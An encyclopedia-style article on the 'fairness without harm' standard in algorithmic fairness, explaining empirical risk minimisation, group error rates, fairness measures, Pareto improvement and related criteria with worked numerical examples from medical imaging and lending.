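# Fairness without harm: requiring fairness gains that leave no group worse off, and how the requirement is tested

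## Groups, error rates and the standard training method

Fairness without harm is a standard in algorithmic fairness for judging attempts to make a machine learning model serve different groups of people more equally. A gain in equality counts only if it makes no group's predictions worse. The standard has drawn particular interest in medicine, where a worse prediction can mean a missed disease.

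In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones and found that it performed unequally across age groups. They used HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions, and split the patients at the age of 60. They measured performance by AUC (defined below), on which guessing scores 50% and perfect performance scores 100%. The network scored about 88% for one age group and about 75% for the other, a gap of 13 points. Patients in the second group face a worse trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms, which cannot be seen from the overall score of 84%.

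The 13-point gap, however, came from a network trained from scratch. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) used the same type of network on the same collection, but they started with one already trained on a large stock of general photographs and searched at length for good training settings. The age gap in their results was about 4 points.

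### From labelled cases to a trained model

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case, here the pixels of a photograph, and returns a category. Most classifiers first compute a score, and the category depends on whether the score passes a threshold. To build a classifier, developers collect cases with known answers, or labels, and let an algorithm adjust the function's parameters until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The correct answer is partly a human decision. For the skin-lesion experiment, Tan and colleagues merged seven diagnoses into two classes, which put basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, in the "benign" class.

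Developers usually divide the data into three parts. They use the training data to fit the parameters and the validation data to choose between candidate models, such as models trained with different step sizes. They use the test data only at the end, to compute the final score. Both skin-lesion experiments use 80% of the images for training and 10% for each of the other parts, which leaves roughly a thousand photographs for testing. The separation matters because a flexible model can memorise its training cases and still do badly on new ones. A validation score also overstates performance, though by less, because the developer chose the model for doing well on the validation data.

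The standard way to fit the parameters is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, build it up from a loss function ℓ, which puts a cost on each pairing of a prediction with a true label; the simplest one charges 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The risk of a classifier *h* is its expected loss over the whole population. Nobody has data on the whole population, so ERM replaces the expectation with an average over the *n* training cases and picks, from a family $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate functions, the one with the lowest average:

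$$h_{\text{erm}} = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training case and $y_i$ is its label. ERM is the ordinary way to train models, and nothing in the formula refers to groups. Researchers measure each group's gain or loss against the ERM model trained on everyone's pooled data with no fairness constraint.

To see how a group fares, one needs a sensitive attribute *A*, a characteristic such as sex, age or race that divides people into groups. The group risk is the expected loss among the members of group *a* alone:

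$$R_a(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X), Y) \mid A = a\big]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, group risk is simply the group's error rate, and accuracy is one minus that.

Accuracy can mislead when one class is rare. About 86% of the HAM10000 images are labeled benign, so a model that called every lesion benign would be about 86% accurate but detect no malignant lesions. Medical papers therefore tend to report AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. A model that gives every lesion the same score has an AUC of 50% whatever the class balance, because ties count as half. The curve plots the true positive rate (the share of malignant lesions that the model flags) against the false positive rate (the share of benign lesions that it flags) as the threshold for flagging changes.

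Two groups with equal AUCs could have quite different error rates at the threshold a clinic uses. Hardt and Recht draw two curves with the same area, but if the false positive rate has to stay below 10%, one reaches a true positive rate of 80% and the other only 50%. A group's AUC measures how well the model ranks that group's malignant lesions above its benign ones, while the overall AUC also compares malignant lesions from one group with benign lesions from the other. The overall AUC is therefore not an average of the group AUCs, and it can fall even when both of them rise.

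### Why a pooled model can favour the larger group

The average that ERM minimises is a weighted sum of the groups' own averages, and the weights are the groups' shares of the training data:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i), y_i\big) = \sum_{a} \frac{n_a}{n}\, \hat{R}_a(h)$$

where $n_a$ is the number of training cases from group *a* and $\hat{R}_a$ is the average loss on them. In HAM10000, 71% of the images come from the younger group and 29% from the older. Cutting the younger group's error by one point lowers the total by 0.71 points; the same cut for the older group lowers it by 0.29. If the two groups' interests conflict, ERM will take a one-point gain for the younger group at the price of anything up to about 2.4 points for the older.

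A sufficiently flexible model may fit both groups well, and then how much weight each group gets in training hardly matters. The groups conflict when one set of parameters has to compromise between them. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) gives a simple example in which a single regression line is fitted to two groups, one twice the size of the other, whose typical values lie far apart. Noise in the measured input flattens the line, so it misses the true relationship, though by less for the larger group.

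A group's error rate depends on more than its size. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's expected error into bias, variance and noise, and shows that the difference between two groups' errors splits the same way. Bias is the error that remains because the type of model suits a group poorly, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Variance is the error due to chance in the training sample, and it tends to be larger for a group with few cases. Noise is the error that no model could remove using the available measurements. A large group can still have a higher error rate than a small one if its outcomes are noisier. When the paper's models predicted deaths among critical-care patients, accuracy for those with cancer varied by as much as 20% between protected groups.

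The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More training cases reduce variance and a better-suited model reduces bias, but neither reduces noise. If noise differs between groups, even the best possible predictor has a gap in error rates between them, and a developer can close it only by measuring something new about people or by adding error for at least one group.

Bias towards the majority group can also return after training. In their 2026 benchmark, Tan and colleagues point out that developers who choose between models by average validation accuracy often favour performance on the majority group and neglect minorities.

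### Four measures of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure how equally a model serves different groups, and four of them recur in work on fairness without harm. In the formulas, $h(X)$ is the prediction, $Y$ is the true label, $a$ and $a'$ are any two groups, and $P_a$ is a probability among members of group $a$.

Accuracy parity means that the model is right equally often in every group:

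$$P_a\big(h(X) = Y\big) = P_{a'}\big(h(X) = Y\big)$$

A model almost never performs exactly equally well on every group, so papers report the gap in performance between the best-served and worst-served groups. For medical data, this is usually a gap in AUC, like the 13 points above.

Demographic parity means that the model hands out each label at the same rate in every group:

$$P_a\big(h(X) = y\big) = P_{a'}\big(h(X) = y\big) \quad \text{for every label } y$$

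This formula does not include the true label, so the measure is poorly suited to diagnosis. If 10% of younger patients' lesions and 24% of older patients' lesions were malignant, a perfect classifier would flag lesions at those rates and fail the measure because the rates differ.

Equalized odds means that, among people whose true condition is the same, the model flags the same share in every group:

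$$P_a\big(h(X) = 1 \mid Y = y\big) = P_{a'}\big(h(X) = 1 \mid Y = y\big) \quad \text{for } y \in \{0, 1\}$$

When 1 stands for malignant, equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, and the flawless classifier satisfies it. Tan and colleagues calculate a score by averaging the two differences in rates and subtracting the result from 100%. Their skin-lesion baseline scored about 90% by age, despite a 13-point gap in AUC. Unlike AUC, equalized odds depends on where the threshold is set.

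Max-min fairness drops the demand for equality and asks for the model whose worst-served group does best. In terms of risk, that is the model with the smallest maximum:

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \; \max_{a} \; R_a(h)$$

The corresponding figure in results tables is worst-group performance, which is 75% in the skin-lesion case. A model can improve this figure while the gap stays the same or widens, if the better-served group improves by as much or more.

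Hardt and Recht sort the many parity criteria into three families: equal acceptance rates (such as demographic parity), equal error rates (such as equalized odds), and equal meaning of a given score in every group. No two of the three can hold at once except in special cases. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a method "improves fairness" unless they know which measure improved.

### Pareto improvement and Pareto optimality

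Economists have an older vocabulary for changes that hurt nobody. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A situation is Pareto optimal when no such improvement remains, so that any further gain for one party costs another something. Here the parties are groups, and being better off means having a lower group risk. Take three models with invented error rates:

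| Model | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM baseline | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Model B | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Model C | 14% | 14% | 0 points |

Model B is a Pareto improvement on the baseline because group 2's error falls by five points and group 1's does not rise. Model C is not a Pareto improvement because it raises group 1's error from 10% to 14%. If these are the only models available, B and C are both Pareto optimal, since switching from either to the other makes one group worse off. The baseline is not Pareto optimal because B improves on it.

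Pareto optimality alone therefore does not protect a group from being made worse off. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) selects the Pareto-optimal model with the smallest maximum group risk. In the table that is C, whose highest group error is 14%, compared with 15% for B, but choosing C would leave group 1 worse off.

Models like B are also harder to find than the table suggests. Suppose some candidate in the family $\mathcal{H}$ had a lower average training loss than the ERM model for one group and no higher loss for the other. Its pooled average would also be lower, so ERM would have selected it instead. Exact ERM therefore yields a model that is Pareto-optimal within $\mathcal{H}$ on the training data. A Pareto improvement has to come from a model outside that family (such as a separate model for each group), from different data, or from training that generalizes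 better to new cases than the baseline's did.

The word "harm" echoes two principles of medical ethics, beneficence (the duty to do what is best for the patient) and non-maleficence (the duty to avoid doing harm). Tan and colleagues invoke both against methods that lower any group's diagnostic performance to achieve parity. In *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark for medical imaging, Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022) invoke them in favour of max-min fairness.

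Under fairness without harm, a method must improve a chosen fairness measure without raising any group's risk above its level under the empirical risk minimization (ERM) baseline.

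## What the criterion requires and how it differs from similar criteria

Tan and colleagues call the limit on each group's risk the no-harm constraint and write it as an inequality that has to hold for each group separately:

$$R_a(h) \le R_a(h_{\text{erm}}) \quad \text{for every group } a$$

Here $h$ is the new model and $h_{\text{erm}}$ is the ordinary pooled one. Each group has its own inequality, so a large gain for one group cannot make up for a small loss to another. In the paper on skin lesions, $h$ is a set of models, one per group, and the model for a patient's group makes the prediction. In their 2026 benchmark, NH-Fair, Tan and colleagues apply the same inequality to any model.

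The ERM model meets the constraint trivially, since its risk for each group equals itself. Tan and colleagues use this fact to show that their search for a better combination of models always has at least one solution, which is to keep the pooled model for everyone. A developer who changes nothing harms nobody, so the criterion needs a second condition. Write $U(h)$ for the chosen measure of unfairness, such as the gap, with lower values being fairer. The second condition is then

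$$U(h) < U(h_{\text{erm}})$$

and the ERM model fails it.

Tan and colleagues state one version of the fairness condition more strictly, requiring equal accuracy in every group. Meeting it exactly may be impossible without harming a group, because one group's outcomes can be noisier than another's. Their procedure therefore looks for the smallest accuracy gap among the combinations that harm no group, and also gives some weight to overall accuracy.

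### Four models against one baseline

Suppose again that the ERM baseline has an error rate of 10% on group A and 20% on group B, and that a developer has four alternatives to it.

| Errors in A and B | Group harmed | Gap | Highest group error | Fairness without harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10%, 20%), the baseline | – | 10 points | 20% | – |
| (10%, 15%) | None | 5 points | 15% | Yes |
| (5%, 18%) | None | 13 points | 18% | Depends on the measure |
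| (12%, 13%) | A | 1 point | 13% | No |
| (20%, 20%) | A | 0 points | 20% | No |

The (10, 15) model passes on either measure of fairness. The (12, 13) model nearly closes the gap, and with 10,000 people in each group it would make 700 fewer errors in B but 200 more in A. It still fails, because the constraint doesn't allow A to be made worse off to help B. The (20, 20) model is perfectly equal, but it doubles A's error rate and leaves B's unchanged, an example of levelling down.

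The (5, 18) model reduces errors for both groups, including the group with the most errors, but widens the gap between them from 10 points to 13. A developer who measures fairness by the gap has to reject this model, while one who measures it by worst-group performance has to accept it.

This happens with real models too. One NH-Fair experiment uses FairFace, a set of about 100,000 face photographs, to compare how accurately a network classifies the ethnicity of men and of women. When Tan and colleagues randomly distorted the training images, a common way to make a network more robust, accuracy for the worse-served sex rose from 66.3% to 67.7%, but the gap between the sexes widened from 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. They put the result in their best category, "Fairness Without Harm", which requires only that accuracy improve for both groups.

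Under the no-harm constraint, any model that narrows the gap also improves worst-group performance, whatever the number of groups. If no group's error has risen, the lowest group error is no higher than before. The gap is the highest error minus the lowest, so it can narrow only if the highest error falls. The (5, 18) model is a counterexample to the reverse, so requiring a narrower gap is stricter than requiring better worst-group performance.

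The criterion compares group averages, so individuals can lose even when their group gains. Suppose the baseline misclassifies 100 of the 1,000 people in group A. A new model that corrects 50 of those errors but makes 40 new ones reduces the total to 90, yet 40 people who had a right result now have a wrong one. The mix of errors can also change. If the 100 errors were 50 missed cancers and 50 false alarms, a model with 80 missed cancers and 20 false alarms has the same error rate and passes the test. To rule that out, a developer has to weight missed cancers more heavily in the loss or apply the inequality to each kind of error separately.

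### Origins in envy-freeness and bargaining

The idea came into machine learning from economics. In the theory of fair division, an allocation is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, carried this over to classifiers that make decisions such as who gets a loan or bail. They measured a group's benefit $B_a$ by the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, and they defined two conditions:

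$$\text{Preferred treatment:} \quad B_a(h_a) \ge B_a(h_{a'}) \quad \text{for all groups } a, a'$$

$$\text{Preferred impact:} \quad B_a(h) \ge B_a(h_{\text{parity}}) \quad \text{for every group } a$$

Preferred treatment means that each group gets at least as much benefit from its own classifier as it would from any other group's. A single classifier for everyone satisfies it automatically. Preferred impact means that each group gets at least as much benefit as under $h_{\text{parity}}$, a classifier that gives all groups equal benefit.

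Zafar and colleagues illustrate the appeal of these conditions with an invented population in which one feature predicts well for women and another predicts well for men. The best single classifier rejects every man. A single classifier constrained to benefit both groups equally does so by rejecting qualified women. Separate classifiers for men and women give both groups more favourable decisions than the equal-benefit classifier, with higher overall accuracy.

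Preferred impact has the same form as the no-harm constraint, but it compares each group's outcome with the equal-benefit classifier instead of ERM, so a classifier can satisfy it even if a group does much worse than under ERM. Suppose an ERM model approves loans for 60% of men and 20% of women, and the equal-benefit classifier approves 30% of each. A classifier that approves 40% of men and 32% of women has preferred impact because both rates exceed 30%, although men's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower than under ERM. Benefit also differs from accuracy. A loan to someone who will default counts as a benefit even though approving it is a mistake, and in medicine a positive result does not benefit a healthy patient.

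*On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) cites Holcombe's argument that envy-freeness is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. It might not be sufficient because a group can have no reason for envy and still be badly served, as when group A's model errs on 40% of A and group B's model would err on 45% of A.

### Rationality and envy-freeness

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, adapted these conditions to medicine. They replaced favourable decisions with accuracy, and they replaced the equal-benefit classifier with a pooled model $h_0$ that ignores group membership. In their setting each group $a$ gets a model $h_a$ of its own, or shares one with similar groups, and they require two guarantees:

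$$\text{Rationality:} \quad R_a(h_a) \le R_a(h_0) \quad \text{for every group } a$$

$$\text{Envy-freeness:} \quad R_a(h_a) \le R_a(h_{a'}) \quad \text{for all groups } a, a'$$

Rationality is the no-harm constraint applied to group-specific models. The names of the two guarantees reflect a thought experiment about whether people would disclose their group truthfully. Members of a group would do better on average to withhold their age or sex if their group's model were less accurate than the pooled one, and to lie about it if another group's model were more accurate for them than their own. When both guarantees hold, a group has no accuracy-related reason to withhold or misreport this information.

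Neither guarantee implies the other. Suppose the pooled model errs on 10% of group A. If A's own model errs on 12% of the group and B's model would err on 18%, envy-freeness holds for A but rationality fails. This can easily happen to a small group whose model has too few cases to learn from. If A's own model errs on 9% and B's would err on only 7%, rationality holds but envy-freeness fails. Tan and colleagues kept rationality, dropped envy-freeness and added the fairness condition. Ustun and colleagues do not require the gap between the groups' error rates to shrink, so a pair of models with errors of 5% and 18% in the earlier table would satisfy their rationality condition.

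The guarantees apply to the most specific groups that the sensitive attributes define, such as older women, rather than to women and older people separately. An average over a broader group can hide harm to part of it. Suppose there are equal numbers of younger and older women, and a new model lowers the error rate from 10% to 6% for younger women but raises it from 10% to 12% for older women. The rate for all women falls from 10% to 9%, even though older women are worse off.

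Ustun and colleagues construct a small dataset to show how a pooled model can disadvantage a group. Each person has a positive or negative label and two yes-or-no features, which give four possible patterns. The cells give the numbers of positive and negative cases.

| Pattern | Group A | Group B | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 50 positive, 101 negative | 100 positive, 50 negative | 150 positive, 151 negative |
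| (0, 1) | 101 positive, 50 negative | 50 positive, 100 negative | 151 positive, 150 negative |
| (1, 0) | 101 positive, 50 negative | 50 positive, 100 negative | 151 positive, 150 negative |
| (1, 1) | 101 positive, 50 negative | 50 positive, 100 negative | 151 positive, 150 negative |

The same pattern points to opposite labels in the two groups. ERM on the pooled data predicts the more common label for each pattern, and in every case one extra person from A makes A's label the more common one. The resulting classifier is the best one for A. It misclassifies 200 of A's 604 members (33%) and 400 of B's 600 (67%), so for B it is less accurate than a coin toss.

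Suppose a developer requires a single model to be equally accurate for both groups. Any prediction that is right for about two-thirds of A is wrong for about two-thirds of B, so the two groups' error rates add up to about 100%. The only way to make them equal is to choose the prediction that is right for most of A on two patterns and the one that is right for most of B on the other two. Each group then has an error rate of 50%, no better than a coin toss. B's accuracy rises by 17 points, while A's falls by the same amount.

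With a separate model for each group, both error rates are 33%. Compared with the pooled model, A's error rate is unchanged and B's is halved. Either group's error rate would rise to 67% if it used the other's model. The pair of models therefore satisfies rationality and envy-freeness. It also meets the fairness-without-harm requirement, whether fairness is measured by the gap between the groups' error rates or by worst-group performance. No single model that ignores group membership could achieve this, because lowering one group's error rate in such a model raises the other's.

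The example is extreme, because real diseases seldom reverse their signs from one group to another. It also depends on the type of model. Developers often give a pooled model the group as an input, and a flexible model could then learn a separate rule for each group. Ustun and colleagues use another constructed dataset to show that a linear classifier may be unable to do this. In that dataset, a single feature predicts opposite labels in two groups. Separate linear models make no errors, but a pooled linear model that includes the group as an input can get at most three of the four combinations of feature and group right, which leaves one group with an error rate of 50%.

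### No unnecessary harm

A similar phrase has a different meaning in Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2019), in *Fairness With Minimal Harm*. They look for a model that does "no unnecessary harm", by which they mean one that is Pareto optimal. From the set $\mathcal{P}$ of Pareto-optimal models, they choose the one with the smallest gap:

$$h^* = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{P}} \; \max_{a,\,a'} \; \big|R_a(h) - R_{a'}(h)\big|$$

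This formula does not use the ERM baseline. Applied to the four alternatives above, the rule excludes (20, 20), because several others are better for both groups, and selects (12, 13), which raises A's error by two points over the baseline. Martinez and colleagues regard that loss as necessary because no other model on the list has so small a gap without being worse for at least one group. They also see their model as a starting point. If a policy demands more equality, developers can add a further correction and see how much error it adds.

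In practice the losses can be large. Martinez and colleagues trained networks to predict from clinical notes which intensive-care patients would die, with groups defined by age, race and outcome. The ordinary network was right about 98% of white patients over 55 who survived and 23% of those who died. Under the minimal-harm method these figures were 75% and 73%, and the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups shrank from 81 percentage points to 17. Accuracy fell for all four groups of survivors and rose for all four groups of patients who died.

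Survivors are far more numerous, so the results look worse when the two outcomes are merged. Accuracy, weighted by the groups' shares of the data, fell by roughly 11 to 17 points in every combination of age and race, which clearly fails the no-harm constraint if risk means the error rate. A hospital might still prefer the new model. For white patients over 55, the method avoided one missed death for about every three additional false alarms, so anyone who considers a missed death more than about three times as bad as a false alarm would say this group gained.

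### Minimax group fairness

In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) study max-min fairness, which they call minimax because it minimises the maximum group error. They argue for it mainly by comparing it with equal error rates. Suppose one of the candidate models errs on 25% of every group. The minimax model has the lowest maximum group error of all the candidates, so it errs on at most 25% of any group, and no group does worse than under the equal-error model.

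That guarantee does not extend to ERM. The difference is clearest in a relaxed version of the problem, in which Diana and colleagues minimise the overall error while keeping every group under a common ceiling $\gamma$:

$$\min_h \; R(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_a(h) \le \gamma \;\text{ for every group } a$$

The no-harm constraint would replace $\gamma$ with a separate ceiling for each group, equal to that group's error rate under ERM. If those rates are 10% for A and 20% for B, a common ceiling of 20% protects B from any loss but allows A's error rate to double.

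The minimax approach has practical advantages over separate models for each group. Groups may overlap, and the finished model does not need group membership as an input, which matters in fields such as credit and insurance where using protected attributes for prediction is illegal. But minimising only one kind of error can be trivial. Diana and colleagues note that a model that never predicts positive has a false positive rate of zero in every group.

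With two groups, minimax fairness and the minimal-harm rule select the same risks. Among Pareto-optimal models, any change that lowers the worse-served group's error must raise the other group's, so the highest error and the gap between the groups both shrink. According to *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, this may not hold with three or more groups. A model may raise both the lowest and the highest error, narrow the gap between them, and still be Pareto optimal because a third group benefits.

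### Positive-sum fairness

Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Positive-Sum Fairness*, drop the demand for more equality altogether. They consider a wider gap acceptable if it comes from better performance and no group pays for it. Given a baseline $M_0$ and several candidates, they look for the best trade-off between two goals, a large gain in overall performance and a large value for the smallest gain that any group $k$ receives:

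$$\max_i \big[\,\text{perf}(M_i) - \text{perf}(M_0)\,\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_i \, \min_k \big[\,\text{perf}_k(M_i) - \text{perf}_k(M_0)\,\big]$$

Because a trade-off could allow some harm, Belhadj and colleagues suggest an optional hard limit, under which neither quantity may be negative. When performance means accuracy, every model that achieves fairness without harm also meets this strict version, since overall accuracy cannot fall if no group's does. But a model can meet the strict version without achieving fairness without harm. For example, if the baseline errors are (10, 20), a model with errors of (5, 20) meets the strict version, even though it widens the gap and does not improve results for the worst-served group.

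Belhadj and colleagues tested the criterion on chest X-rays with five groups based on self-reported race. For lung lesions, a network that also received the patient's race as input had a higher AUC than the baseline in every group they compared, but a larger AUC gap between groups. A network trained to suppress information about race had a smaller gap, but at least one group's AUC fell below its baseline level. A conventional comparison of gaps would have favoured the second network. However, a small group's gain or loss could be due to chance, because the test set had 3,403 images and the study included any group with at least five positive and five negative cases.

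They acknowledge that their approach may steer effort towards large or well-represented groups, which influence overall performance the most, and recommend using it alongside other measures.

### A case on which all four criteria disagree

Three groups of equal size are enough to separate the four criteria. The error rates below are invented.

| Model | A | B | C | Average | Gap | Selected under |
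|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM baseline | 10% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 10 points | – |
| Model 1 | 10% | 17% | 15% | 14% | 7 points | Fairness without harm |
| Model 2 | 15% | 16% | 14% | 15% | 2 points | No unnecessary harm |
| Model 3 | 12% | 15% | 15% | 14% | 3 points | Minimax group fairness |
| Model 4 | 4% | 19% | 13% | 12% | 15 points | Positive-sum fairness |

Models 2 and 3 both raise A's error above 10%, so they fail the no-harm constraint. Model 2 has the smallest gap, and no other model is at least as good for every group, so it is the choice under the minimal-harm rule. Model 3 has the lowest maximum group error, 15%. Model 4 does best on both positive-sum goals because it lowers the average error by three points and every group's error by at least one. Only Model 1 narrows the gap and harms no group. If fairness were measured by worst-group performance, Model 4 would also pass,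 but Model 1 would still be better, with a highest group error of 17% against 19%.

### Other baselines

The meaning of "no harm" also depends on what a developer compares the new model with. In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) start from the algorithm an organisation already uses. They call it improvable if some permissible alternative is more accurate for each of two groups and also less unfair, by specified amounts. If the existing algorithm has accuracies of 90% and 80% for the two groups, an alternative with 91% and 85% would improve their accuracy by about 1% and 6% in relative terms and reduce the gap by 40%.

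Auerbach and colleagues' definition concerns whether a better algorithm exists, which matters in American discrimination law. A policy that burdens one protected group more than others may be lawful if it serves a legitimate interest, but generally not if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest equally well. They applied their test to an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol patients in an intensive care-management programme, and rejected the hypothesis that the algorithm's accuracy and fairness could not be improved together.

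Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, use a much lower baseline. They treat the choice of a single model as a bargain between groups, in which a baseline predictor $f_0$ is what everyone gets if the talks fail. A bargain is individually rational if no group ends up worse off than under $f_0$. They measure each group's gain as a share of the most it could gain from a model chosen for that group alone:

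$$\rho_a(f) = \frac{R_a(f_0) - R_a(f)}{R_a(f_0) - R_a(f_a^*)}$$

where $f_a^*$ is the best available model for group $a$. They then choose the model whose lowest share is highest.

In one example, Han and colleagues predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age. A common alternative to their method, minimax regret, minimises the largest shortfall between any group's results and those of its own best model. It gave the non-white group 82% of its possible gain and the white group −74%, so predictions for white workers were worse than under the baseline. Han and colleagues' method gave each group 57% of its possible gain.

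Han and colleagues prove that their method never leaves a group worse off than the baseline. But their usual baseline is a predictor that gives everyone the same answer, such as the average income. A model can beat that baseline and still be far worse for a group than ERM. Suppose always predicting the most common label errs on 40% of each group, and ERM errs on 10% of A and 20% of B. A model that errs on 16% of both groups is then individually rational but harms A relative to ERM. Using the ERM model as the baseline $f_0$ would turn individual rationality into the no-harm constraint. If ERM had found the exact optimum within a family of models, the groups would then have nothing to bargain over within that family, since the ERM model is Pareto optimal there.

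## How equality constraints can make every group worse off

Most fairness methods look for the model with the fewest errors among those that keep some rate equal, or nearly equal, across groups. This condition limits the difference between groups but does not set the rate itself. If a test detects 80% of cancers in men and 60% in women, detecting 80%, 60% or 0% in both sexes would satisfy it. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) traces levelling down to this ambiguity. Developers choose the most accurate model that meets the condition, and that model is often one that lowers a group's rate.

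### How parity adds errors

A developer can always equalize accuracy by making the model worse for the better-served group. The earlier baseline errs on 10% of group A and 20% of group B. The developer can turn it into the model that errs on 20% of each just by reversing the answers for a random one in eight members of A, since those answers go from 90% right to 10% right.

Demographic parity can add errors even when the groups start with equal error rates. Take an invented screening programme with 1,000 people in each of two groups, sorted by their true probability of having a disease:

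| Probability of disease | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 100 |
| 60% | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 500 | 700 |

The disease affects 42% of group A and 26% of group B. If a missed case is as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to flag everyone whose probability of having the disease is above 50%, which is 40% of A and 20% of B. Demographic parity requires flagging the same share of each group, so at least one group has to give up its best rule.

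| Rule | Flagged in A and B | Error, A | Error, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone above 50% | 40%, 20% | 16% | 16% |
| Lower A to B's share | 20%, 20% | 26% | 16% |
| Raise B to A's share | 40%, 40% | 16% | 26% |
| Meet in the middle | 30%, 30% | 18% | 18% |
| Flag nobody | 0%, 0% | 42% | 26% |

The most accurate way to comply is to flag 30% of each group, which raises the error rate in both. The programme stops flagging the 100 people in A with a 60% probability and starts flagging the 100 people in B with a 40% probability. Each change adds 20 errors. Any other common share would require changing decisions about people at 90% or 10%, which adds 80 errors per 100 people. Parity therefore adds fewer errors when more people are close to the threshold.

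Flagging nobody also satisfies demographic parity. It even satisfies equalized odds, since the true and false positive rates are zero in both groups, but it misses every case.

### What happens to an ideal classifier

The 50% rule in this example is a Bayes-optimal classifier, which means that no other classifier using the same information has a lower risk. *Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, March 2026) analyses what equality constraints do to such classifiers. It assumes complete knowledge of the population, so its results do not depend on small samples or poor training. There are two groups and two labels, and a false alarm has a loss of $c$ while a missed case has a loss of $1-c$. The constraint caps the gap between the groups in one of three rates: the share who get a positive decision, the true positive rate or the false positive rate.

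The best classifier under such a constraint gives a positive decision when

$$\eta(v) > c + \lambda\,\nu(v)$$

Here $v$ is the information about a person and $\eta(v)$ is the probability that the person's true label is positive. The term $\lambda\,\nu(v)$ is the fairness correction, which is zero without a constraint. Its effect depends on whether $v$ includes the person's group.

If it does, each group in effect gets its own threshold. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) gives formulas in which the correction for demographic parity is a fixed amount per group. Yang and colleagues call the group with the higher rate under the unconstrained classifier advantaged. They prove that the constraint never lowers this group's threshold and never raises the other group's. The advantaged group's rate therefore falls or stays the same, the disadvantaged group's rises or stays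 the same, and a tighter constraint strengthens both effects.

In the screening example, parity raises the share of B that the programme flags from 20% to 30%, but it lowers B's precision, the share of positive decisions that are correct, from 75% to 63%. A's precision rises from 82.5% to 90%.

This guarantee applies only to positive decisions. In the example, B's error rate rose from 16% to 18%. When a classifier can use group membership, its unconstrained version already makes the best decision for every person in both groups, so a constraint cannot lower either group's risk. More positive decisions are not always a benefit either, even in lending. Yang and colleagues note that people who borrow and then default damage their credit scores.

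### When the classifier cannot use the group

Where the law forbids using group membership, as in American lending, a classifier can only adjust its threshold according to other features. The equality constraint raises the threshold for people whose features are more typical of the advantaged group and lowers it for people whose features are more typical of the disadvantaged group. Some members of the disadvantaged group have features more typical of the advantaged group, so they face the higher threshold too. Yang and colleagues call people whose features suggest the wrong group "masked" candidates.

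Suppose a lender knows only whether applicants own a home. In group A, 500 of 1,000 applicants own one, and in group B, 300 of 1,000 do. In both groups, 60% of homeowners would repay a loan, compared with 10% of other applicants. The most accurate rule is to lend only to homeowners.

| Rule | Approved in A and B | Error, A | Error, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 50%, 30% | 25% | 19% |
| Parity, lender may use the group | 30%, 30% | 29% | 19% |
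| Parity, lender may not use the group | 0%, 0% | 35% | 25% |

A lender who may use group membership in its decisions can achieve parity by turning down 200 of A's homeowners, which leaves B unaffected. If the lender may not use group membership, it has to approve homeowners and non-homeowners at the same rate. Turning down all 800 homeowners adds 160 errors, while approving all 1,200 non-homeowners adds 960. The most accurate way to achieve parity is therefore to lend to nobody, which makes both groups worse off.

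Different repayment rates can reverse the result. If 90% of homeowners and 40% of the others would repay, approving everyone causes fewer errors than rejecting everyone, so both groups' approval rates rise to 100%. Error rates still rise, from 25% to 35% in A and from 31% to 45% in B. A change that levels up approval rates can therefore violate the no-harm constraint.

Yang and colleagues give conditions that guarantee each outcome. For every combination of features $x$ they calculate

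$$\zeta(x) = \frac{\eta(x) - c}{\nu(x)}$$

which is the value of $\lambda$ at which the decision about $x$ changes. Both groups' rates fall or stay the same if, as the constraint tightens, the classifier would reject everyone with advantaged-looking features before it accepted anyone new. They rise or stay the same if it would accept everyone with disadvantaged-looking features before it rejected anyone.

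These conditions are strict. For instance, the guarantee that both rates fall does not apply if the unconstrained classifier already accepts some people with disadvantaged-looking features. In less extreme populations, acceptances and rejections happen together, and either group can gain or lose.

When a rule ignores group membership, an equality constraint can lower one group's risk, because the best single rule for the whole population may be a poor one for that group. But the rule with the lowest overall risk is Pareto optimal, just as exact ERM is on its training data, so the constraint can lower one group's risk only by raising the other's.

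### An earlier result on fitted models

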